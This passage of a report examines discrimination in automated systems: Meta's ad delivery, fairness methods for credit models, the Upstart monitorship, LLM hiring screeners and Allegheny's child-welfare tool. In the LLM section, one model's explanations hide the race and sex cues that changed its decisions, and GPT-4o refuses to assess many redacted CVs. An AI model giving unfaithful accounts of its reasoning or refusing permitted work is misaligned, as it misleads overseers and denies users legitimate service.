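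The adverts for the whole audit cost nearly $5,000, which is cheap for a regulator but expensive for a researcher who wants to repeat the audit regularly.

### Complaints in the Netherlands and France

The campaign organisation Global Witness ran a simpler test in 2023, placing job adverts in Britain, the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa. Men made up 91% of the people who saw its adverts for mechanics, according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, while the adverts for preschool teachers went mainly to women. The results led the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes to file four complaints, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

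On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook's adverts in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex when it showed job adverts to Dutch users. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* identifies the ruling as Opinion 2025-17. Prakken d'Oliveira, a Dutch law firm, explains that the decision rests on the national equal treatment act, which is based on EU law.

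The Institute found that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. It also held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, according to Dotto's (2025) CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. This reasoning helps outside auditors considerably. Mechanics and preschool teachers need different qualifications, which could have explained the difference in the Global Witness test, an objection that Imana and colleagues had worked to remove. The Institute nevertheless left it to Meta, which had the data, to explain the difference.

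France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and called this indirect discrimination, in a decision quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Global Witness, Fondation des Femmes and the engineers' association Femmes Ingénieures brought the complaint, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Kumararajah writes in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that the body gave Meta three months to set out corrective measures.

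Meta rejected the French ruling in November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It had also disputed earlier claims in the US. When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company responded that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery systems created discrimination. In another US case, it argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The audits contradict this argument, because the researchers made identical choices for adverts that reached very different people.

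Neither equality body can fine a company, but Dutch organisations take measures after more than three-quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination, according to a government letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

### The Variance Reduction System

US authorities had already obtained a change to the delivery algorithm itself, though only for housing. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging among other things that its algorithms used protected traits to decide who received housing adverts. The two sides announced a settlement the same day, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum under the act, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta later chose to use the VRS for job and credit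 adverts too.

VRS compares the people who see an advert with those who could have seen it. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each group, the system calculates two shares:

eligible ratio = group's share of all advert impressions in the eligible audience over 30 days

delivery ratio = group's share of this advert's impressions

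variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum runs over all groups, separately for sex and race. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% but men receive 40% of an advert's impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. That is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode with BISG.

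While the advert runs, VRS repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce it. The model that makes these adjustments predicts which ones will help, using the latest variance and a numerical summary of each potential viewer. It is not given any individual's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used those traits directly. VRS measures who sees an advert, so it can correct a disparity caused by either prices or relevance predictions, whereas switching off the predictions would leave the price effect in place.

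In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for the share of housing adverts that must stay within a given variance.

| Limit on variance | Adverts with 300 or more impressions | Adverts with 1,000 or more impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

An advert can meet the 10% limit and still fail the four-fifths rule. In the example with a 40:60 split, men receive two-thirds as many impressions as women, an impact ratio of 0.67, which would fail. A variance of 5% corresponds to a split of 45:55 and a ratio of 0.82, which would pass.

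### What the reviewer could check

The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Guidehouse received Meta's counts of impressions by group for each housing advert with at least 300 impressions, recalculated the variances and compared the results with the targets. This let it find mistakes in Meta's arithmetic, but it had little means of checking the counts themselves because it could not inspect Meta's internal data and ran no adverts of its own.

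Imana, Shen and colleagues identify several ways Meta could meet the targets without showing an advert to more people. For example, variance is calculated from impressions rather than people, so an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced if the eligible audience had equal numbers of men and women.

The targets also give every advert the same weight, however many people see it. Since only 81% of the larger adverts had to meet the 10% limit for race, Meta could in principle have met the target without correcting the biggest 19%. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing adverts, the biggest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. The researchers do not allege that Meta did this, but they recommend separate targets for small and large adverts, which would prevent it.

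### Testing VRS with purchased adverts

The researchers also tested the system itself, using adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran two copies of each advert for a day, with a $20 budget per copy. They labelled one copy as a housing advert, which switches VRS on, but not the other. They repeated this with different audiences to make 36 pairs, half for sex and half for race.

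The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS, so there was less to correct. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios and estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS adverts, which makes those adverts look closer to the target than they may have been. But the change in who saw the adverts does not depend on that estimate. Black users received 60–65% of the hair product's impressions without VRS and 43–44% with it.

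On average, an advert with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people for the same money, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert than before. An employer or landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach a smaller but more balanced audience, and some members of the group the system is meant to help would miss the advert too.

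VRS also reduced variance much less for adverts the settlement didn't cover. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, Black users still received 55–60% of the impressions, and the variance stayed above 10%. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to these adverts and had no agreed targets to meet.

The researchers then split the budget, replacing one $20 VRS campaign with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most pairs, each group saw more of the advert than under VRS, so balanced delivery does not seem to require the higher cost. However, the method uses race and sex openly, and a platform may reject such campaigns for jobs, as Lambrecht and Tucker found. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf, using the estimates of race it already makes for VRS. *Into the Unknown*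 (2026), a study with a US state agency, examines what an advertiser can do on its own to reduce sex skew on Google, and what this costs.

The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, the date given in a letter to the court that Docket Alarm reproduces. It no longer obliges Meta to run VRS or submit figures to a reviewer, and it is unclear whether Meta still uses VRS. An outsider could check by repeating the paired test, at about $40 a pair. If adverts with the housing label consistently reach the same mix of people as unlabelled copies, even for products that normally attract one group, Meta has probably switched VRS off.

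## Changing the system

Meta's Variance Reduction System corrects a disparity by changing bids after other models have made their predictions. An operator that controls its own model can intervene earlier by changing what the model predicts, what information it receives or how training penalizes mistakes. These repairs differ in how much they reduce accuracy and how much legal risk they create.

### Targets, inputs and weights

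If a bad target caused the disparity, the most direct repair is to replace it, as with the retrained health algorithm. The main difficulty is getting the data, because someone must have recorded a better measure for every group.

US lenders often start by reviewing a model's inputs. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders test for discrimination. One regulator described lenders that keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs. They ban red inputs, investigate yellow ones and accept green ones because these have a clear connection to credit. The lenders are looking for *close proxies*, inputs that predict repayment solely or largely because they correlate with a protected trait. Removing a close proxy reduces accuracy only slightly because it adds little other information. Removing an input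 that is informative in its own right reduces accuracy more, and the remaining inputs may still reveal the trait.

A lender can also change an input. Upstart, an online lending platform, uses borrowers' education to predict whether they will repay. It once grouped colleges by their students' average admissions test scores. After criticism from campaigners, it switched to graduates' average income and adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). For example, graduates of these colleges might earn $50,000 on average and other graduates $60,000. A college in the first set whose graduates earn $55,000 is 10% above its set's average, so the model treats it like a college in the second set whose graduates earn $66,000. The adjustment removes the average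 income gap between the two sets, along with any information about repayment that the gap might have provided.

Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. In the earlier example of 900 people in one group and 100 in another, ordinary training produced a rule that was right for 855 people in the larger group and 60 in the smaller, rather than one that was right for 846 and 68. If each person in the smaller group counts twice, the weighted totals become 975 and 982, and training produces the second rule. Any weight above 1.125 has this effect, though the second rule makes one more mistake overall. Amsterdam reweighted the training data of a welfare model in this way. The developer has to find a suitable weight by retraining and measuring. Reweighting does not help if the smaller group's records are wrong, because the model then fits those errors more closely.

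### A limit on disparity during training

A developer can instead write the disparity into the training problem:

minimise error(h) subject to |selection rate of A − selection rate of B| ≤ ε

Here *h* is any model that training could produce. Training searches for the model with the fewest errors among those whose selection rates for groups A and B differ by at most ε. If ε is 0.05, a model that selects 60% of one group and 55% of the other is acceptable, but one that selects 60% and 50% is not. A smaller ε rules out more models, so the lowest achievable error stays the same or rises.

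Training can also penalise disparity instead of strictly limiting it. It then minimises error + λ × disparity, where λ is the weight given to disparity. With λ = 0.2, the model's error rate may rise by up to 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point by which the gap narrows. In *adversarial debiasing*, a second model detects disparities in the first model's results, and training uses this feedback to reduce them.

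All these methods need group data during training, but the finished model can make decisions without it. The limit on disparity applies only to the training data, so the developer still has to measure the disparity among new people.

### Thresholds and the protected trait

Setting a different threshold for each group needs no retraining and can equalise selection rates or error rates almost exactly. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) argue that this can harm members of every group. Their example is lung cancer screening, using estimated risks for people in a US screening trial and a recommended threshold of 2%.

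| Group | Share above 2% risk | Threshold for equal screening rates | Share of cancers missed at 2% | Threshold for equal miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |

At 2% risk, the expected benefit of a scan equals its drawbacks, which include false alarms and complications from biopsies. Equal screening rates would deny a worthwhile scan to a Black patient with a risk of 2.4% and give an Asian patient with a risk of 1.5% a scan that is likely to do more harm than good. The argument depends on the risk estimates being accurate for every group. It is also weaker for jobs, because most applicants benefit from an offer whatever their score, and a lower threshold burdens the employer or other applicants.

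Supporters of using race as an input say it makes decisions more accurate for everyone. If two groups with the same smoking history have different rates of cancer, a model that ignores group membership underestimates the risk in one and overestimates it in the other. COMPAS had this problem with sex, and a model that used sex as an input could have corrected it.

Opponents reply that race-based scores make race look like a biological cause and can lead doctors to treat patients differently because of their race. A US calculator that predicts the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean predicted systematically lower chances for Black and Hispanic women. Its developers replaced it with a version that does not use race and has similar overall accuracy, though they did not report accuracy for each group. Using race can also worsen the effects of predicting the wrong target. For example, adding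 race to a model that predicts medical spending widened the gap in illness.

With limited exceptions, US lending law treats using a protected trait or a close proxy as an input to a credit model as direct discrimination, even if it reduces a disparity. Setting separate thresholds by race could also count as direct discrimination. Lenders therefore use group data to test and choose models but not to score applicants. This is safer but still carries some legal risk. The Justice Department has objected that the EEOC's guidelines pressure employers to discriminate, and the same objection could apply to choosing a model for its effect on racial disparities.

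### Choosing among equally accurate models

A lender can reduce a disparity without giving the model any protected trait. It can train many models and, among those that predict about equally well, choose the one with the smallest disparity. Equally accurate models can differ in disparity because accuracy measures how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of who bears them. Training also involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order, so retraining on the same data can change the decisions for borderline applicants.

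Suppose a lender tests three models on 10,000 white and 10,000 Black applicants, of whom 8,000 and 7,000 would repay.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approval ratio | Loans repaid | Loans not repaid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 7,900 | 5,500 | 0.70 | 12,200 | 1,200 | 80.0% |
| B | 7,400 | 6,000 | 0.81 | 12,200 | 1,200 | 80.0% |
| C | 7,000 | 6,400 | 0.91 | 12,150 | 1,250 | 79.5% |

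Models A and B give the lender the same numbers of good and bad loans, but B passes the four-fifths rule and A fails it. Model C narrows the gap further but results in 50 more bad loans.

In a US disparate impact claim against a lender, the claimant first shows that a model disadvantages a protected group, and the lender then shows that the model serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by pointing to a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that would meet that need with a smaller disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such a model exists in nearly all cases and that lenders should have to look for one, since claimants are poorly placed to find it. US regulators have since retreated from disparate impact, and the CFPB has removed it from its credit rules, although courts have consistently found that the statute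 behind those rules covers it.

Switching from A to B denies loans to at least 500 white applicants whom A would have approved and gives loans to at least 500 Black applicants whom A would have rejected. Which individuals are affected may depend on random details of training. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites Creel and Hellman's concern that such decisions are arbitrary. That concern applies equally to A, because the lender also picked it from many equally accurate models.

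### The limits of a search

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that accuracy and equal approval rates are mathematically incompatible only for extremely accurate models, though a lender might object that they always are. If 8,000 of 10,000 white applicants and 7,000 of 10,000 Black applicants would repay, a lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve exactly those applicants, and its approval rates would differ by ten points. To close that gap, it would have to refuse 1,000 white applicants who would repay or approve 1,000 Black applicants who would not.

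Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves minus *w* times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where *w* reflects the cost of bad loans. An equally useful rule with no disparity exists whenever the model's usefulness is at most

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, w × n₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

In this formula, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, p₁ and p₂ are their repayment rates (with p₁ the higher), and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers. In the example, with *w* = 1, U* is 1 − (10,000 ÷ 15,000) × 0.1, or 0.93. Model A approves 81% of good borrowers and 24% of bad ones, so its usefulness is only 0.57. This gap disproves the claim that no alternative can exist, but it does not show that the lender could train one, because the proof assumes that someone knows who will repay.

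Finding the best alternative is also hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a better model exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But if the lender knows the full distribution of applicants, an efficient method can get as close as the lender wants to the smallest possible disparity. A lender could therefore reasonably miss the best model, but missing a large improvement would suggest that it searched poorly.

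Given enough freedom, claimants could abuse a purely numerical standard by building a model that fits past records perfectly and shows no disparity on them, but fails on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate and significantly less discriminatory in future use.

They also tested a simple search. They trained 100 models, measured the disparity of each on data held back from training, picked the model with the lowest disparity and checked it on fresh data. On a data set for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, the search cut the disparity by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about one point for random forests, a method that combines many trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful. On a smaller German credit data set, where disparities were already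 tiny, the search made no significant difference. On the income data, the chosen model turned out to have the lowest disparity of the 100 between 30% and 73% of the time, depending on the method. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and punishing it for that would discourage searching.

The lender also needs to know when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, derive an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best of the *t* trained so far:

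1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

The limit holds throughout the search with probability 1 − α. Multiplying it by the best model's disparity gives an upper bound on the expected gain from one more model, and the lender can stop once that gain is not worth the cost of training. With α = 0.05 and a best disparity of five points, the bound is 0.56 points after 61 models and 0.09 after 501. With limited test data, the guarantee also needs an assumption about how much better the best results look than they really are because of chance.

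In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the lowest and highest disparities among retrained models were often about 20% apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so expense is a poor reason not to search for a less discriminatory one, at least with simple models. But each data set had only 3,000 records. A lender with many more records would probably find less variation, because more data narrows the range of models that perform well.

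### The dispute over Upstart

In December 2020 Upstart and two campaign groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to monitor Upstart's credit model. The firm found no sign that individual inputs were close proxies for race, but Black applicants were approved at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. Such a gap is common in credit models and does not by itself prove a violation, but the agreed method required a search for alternatives.

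The monitor searched for alternative models by varying the model's settings and combinations of inputs. It would not recommend an alternative that performed meaningfully worse, created a significant disparity for another group or predicted risk much less accurately for some groups. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) identified a model that would probably have met these conditions. Upstart had updated its own model by then, so the monitor recommended applying this search method to future versions instead.

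The monitor and Upstart could not agree on what "meaningfully worse" meant. The monitor estimated the range within which the existing model was likely to perform and accepted any alternative whose estimated performance fell inside it. Upstart compared the two models' performance directly and allowed only for uncertainty in the difference.

In the example of three models, with 20,000 test applicants, a 95% interval for model A's accuracy runs from 79.45% to 80.55%. Model C, at 79.5%, falls inside it and would pass a simple version of the monitor's test. But both models scored the same applicants, so comparing them directly makes a small difference easier to detect. If they disagree on 1,800 applicants, the minimum consistent with the table, A is correct on 950 of them and C on 850. That gives a *z* of 100 ÷ √1,800, or 2.4, so C is significantly less accurate than A.

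Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether C is less accurate, while the monitor asked whether the loss is large enough to matter to the business. Upstart argued that it is, because the company relies on money from lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to errors in predicting risk. The monitor replied that some lenders already tolerate larger drops in other circumstances. For example, a lender that rebuilds a model only after its performance has fallen by 5% has little basis for calling a smaller drop unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. The monitor also found that an alternative would predict defaults about as well as the existing model, though Upstart's model also predicts early repayment. The monitor's estimates of the effect on business were mixed.

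The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Relman Colfax accepted that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that a lender demanding equal performance would "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative model, and that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". The existing model has been tuned to its own performance measure, so an alternative will usually score slightly lower.

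Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including a search whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed its own search based on adversarial debiasing but, citing cost, planned to use it mainly when the ratio falls below 0.80. The monitor did not validate Upstart's claim that this method works well. Upstart also proposed lower interest rates for disadvantaged groups, identified by neighbourhood, under a US rule that lets lenders design credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow. This rule is one of the few exceptions that allow lenders to consider race openly. The campaign groups and the monitor did not endorse the plan.

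### Repairs to language models

Employers who screen applicants with a language model usually rent it from another company and cannot retrain it. Their easiest fix is to add an instruction to the prompt telling the model to ignore race and sex. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions on models that decided whom to interview. With simple prompts, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, three leading commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points, despite the instructions. The gap for Mistral Small, a model with downloadable weights, rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

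Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning also didn't help spot bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its explanations never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. They averaged the activations for texts about white and Black people, and for texts about men and women. The difference between two averages gives a direction *u* along which the model distinguishes the groups. For each activation *v*, the edit replaces its position along that direction with the midpoint *b* between the two groups:

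v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If texts about men average 6 along this direction and texts about women average 2, the edit moves every text to 4 and leaves the rest of its representation unchanged. In the same realistic tests, the edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually to below one. It also worked when the CVs revealed race only through membership of a college's alumni group, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts.

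The edit reduced general ability only slightly in most models. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3 model. The researchers compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. To make the edit, an employer also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers do not usually give.

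Later work supports the finding that instructions are unreliable. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 Japanese CVs with men's and women's names. The models scored women 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale, and telling them to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), no prompt reduced bias consistently, and asking the models for their reasoning lowered applicants' chances of being hired by 15% in one data set and 26% in another.

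Removing names worked much better in the Japanese test, where it eliminated nearly all of the gap. But GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the CVs with redacted names, apparently because the redaction triggered its safety filter. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models still showed bias when anonymised CVs contained subtle cultural markers, and that asking for a rationale tended to increase the bias.

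The evidence for internal edits is less settled. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested one on a system that recommends items to users. The edit reduced the system's internal sensitivity to gender, but the gap between its recommendations for men and women did not shrink to match. Developers therefore have to test the system's decisions as well as its activations. The method in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tries a range of edit strengths and picks one that reduces a protected trait's effect while keeping enough accuracy.

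Reducing one bias can also leave another in place or, as *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns, make it worse. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, but disabled applicants 6% less often than others. Edits for race and sex would not address the disadvantage for disabled people. Models without that training had weaker biases in the same directions, which is evidence against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that later training reversed an earlier bias.

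### Withdrawal

If no repair is good enough, the operator can stop using the system, as Amazon did with its recruiting tool. This doesn't require data on group membership or a better target to predict, and it ends the system's errors at once, but it also gives up whatever the system did well. A company that hands the decisions back to the recruiters whose past choices trained the model may get the same disparity, so it should measure the disparity in their decisions before and after the change.

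## What human review of single cases can correct

An operator that keeps an imperfect system can have a person review each recommendation and make the final decision. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors who did this barely changed the racial mix of the patients selected, and in several experiments reviewers made disparities worse. But call screeners at a child protection agency in Pennsylvania and recruiters at a Danish company made decisions with smaller disparities than the recommendations they received.

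### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Each year, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives several thousand reports, called *referrals*, that a child may be in danger. State law requires the county to investigate any allegation of abuse. For other referrals, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. An investigation may lead to nothing, to services for the family or, in severe cases, to a court order removing the child. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but about half of its referrals involve a Black child.

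Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records to make predictions about each child in a referral. The first version predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Since late 2018, the tool has predicted only removal to foster care. Its inputs have included earlier referrals, jail and juvenile probation records, and the use of public mental health services, but not race.

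The tool converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers about 5% of the children in the developers' test data. The screener and the supervisor see one result for the whole family, based on the child with the highest score, and the supervisor makes the final decision. For the highest scores, generally 18 and above, the default is to investigate. Only a supervisor can override this, and must document the reason.

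### Workers compared with the tool alone

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. They assumed that the county would then have investigated every referral with a score of 15 or more, which it labels "high risk". The county later told the researchers that some of their data was unreliable and sent a better set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated all the calculations with the new data in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper.

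| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 10 or more | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 points |
| Tool alone, only cases with the default | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

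The last two rows follow from the researchers' counts of children at each risk level. Workers investigated Black children 17.7 percentage points less often than the 15-point rule would have, and white children 6.9 percentage points less often, which cut the racial gap in investigation rates by more than half.

The other two rows make it unlikely that the rule's larger gap is a product of its low threshold. The rule would have investigated more children than the workers did, about 59% compared with 47%. But a rule that investigated only the default cases would have reached 27% of children and still produced a larger gap than the workers did.

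In the table, workers' decisions with the tool were almost the same as their decisions without it, so they may largely have carried on as before. This does not show that they examined the tool's recommendations and corrected them. There is evidence that the score did influence them. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived.

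De-Arteaga and colleagues also studied a technical fault that gave some families the wrong score during the tool's first year and a half. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could look up the records behind a score, which may have helped them notice that it did not fit the family. But the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. A miscalculated score is easier to catch than a bad target because it conflicts with the file in front of the screener.

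### Why workers disagreed with the score

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Several said the tool gave too little weight to the allegation itself. In one case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's mental health medication. The tool recommended no investigation, but the screener wanted one because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar report before. In another case, a family with a long history of referrals and mental health treatment scored 20. The screener wanted to close the case because the child was already in custody, so a home investigation would do no good.

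Nine of the 13 workers said that the tool scored families too high if they had long official records and too low if they did not. One said that "if you were poor and you're on welfare, you're gonna score higher". Therapy that a family pays for privately does not appear in the county's data. Black families tend to have more contact with public agencies, so a worker who discounts old records will, on average, lower Black families' assessed risk more than other families', even without thinking about race.

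GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, an account by one of the researchers, describes a worker reviewing a report that a couple had neglected their one-year-old and used cocaine. The worker checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug use, and said that a prison term ten years earlier had nothing to do with the present. The worker concluded that the county should investigate, which matched the tool's recommendation.

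Five screeners said they also considered whether racial bias had affected the referral. One imagined a caller from another background who hears a Black parent swear at a child and reports it as abuse, although nobody has hurt the child. Bias can also keep a family out of the records. A 15-year-old white boy needed nine root canals after five years without seeing a dentist. The dentist knew this but did not report the family, and the screener believed this was because the boy was white.

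Other workers said they never looked at race, and most described the smaller gap as an unintended result of judging each family's circumstances. These answers may be incomplete, since workers have a reason not to mention race when anti-discrimination law applies to their investigations. The researchers had also shown workers the figures before asking them to explain the gap. The interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The workers' explanation of the smaller gap is therefore plausible but untested.

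### Whether the workers were right to disagree

A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, because the gap would also have shrunk if workers had ignored real danger to Black children. In the original data, the tool alone was right more often than the workers, for 51.0% of children compared with 46.5%. In the corrected data, the workers were right more often, for 50.4% compared with the tool's 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that the tool was more accurate and concluded that they could not tell from the data which was.

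The accuracy measure was also weak. A decision to investigate counted as right if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate counted as right if neither happened. But an investigation makes removal more likely, so the decision being tested affects the outcome used to judge it. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same child after the opposite decision.

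Workers also objected to the tool's targets. A second report may come from a former partner seeking revenge, and a child may enter foster care because of a conflict with a parent that involves no abuse. Screeners were trying to judge whether a child was safe now, for example whether there was food in the house, while the tool predicted what the agency would do over two years. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging the workers by the tool's targets to scoring players in a game they are not playing.

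### How the design raises Black families' scores

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), supports the workers' suspicion about official records. The ACLU obtained the county's data on referrals from 2010 to 2014 and the weights that a later version of the tool gave each input. In 27% of referrals involving a Black household, someone in the household had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other referrals. For records of time in the county jail, the figures were 65% and 40%.

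Some of these inputs record whether a person has *ever* appeared in a database. A parent who spent one night in jail decades ago, without a conviction, can never remove that record. Records of mental health treatment had a similar effect. Among people whose data were otherwise identical, the auditors found that scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had a record of using these services.

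The juvenile probation records added almost nothing to the tool's accuracy. The developers had measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not. When the auditors retrained the model without these records, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Among families with a probation record, the share that the tool labelled high risk fell by more than 10%.

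Giving each family a single result had a larger effect. When the auditors scored children individually, similar shares of Black and other families received each score, except at the two ends of the scale. When they labeled each household by its highest-scoring child, 33% of Black households were labeled high risk, compared with 20% of other households. In the ACLU's example, three siblings score 5, 10 and 18, and the referral concerns only the child who scores 5, but the county's rule labels the whole family high risk. Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children, so family size does not explain the difference.

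The county could change both features once for all families, whereas a screener has to notice their effect in each file. But the audit does not show how a redesigned tool would have changed workers' decisions. It also cannot distinguish unfair records from real differences in need. Doing so would require a measure of harm to children from outside the agencies whose records the tool uses.

### The gap before and after the tool

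Cheng and colleagues compared workers with a tool acting alone, which the county has never allowed. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead asked whether workers' decisions became more equal after the tool arrived. They studied 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, leaving out those that the county must investigate by law. Their basic estimate is a difference between two gaps:

effect = (Black rate − white rate after the tool) − (Black rate − white rate before it)

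Before the county began using the tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among referrals with similar allegations, family characteristics and risk scores, the gap started at 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1.

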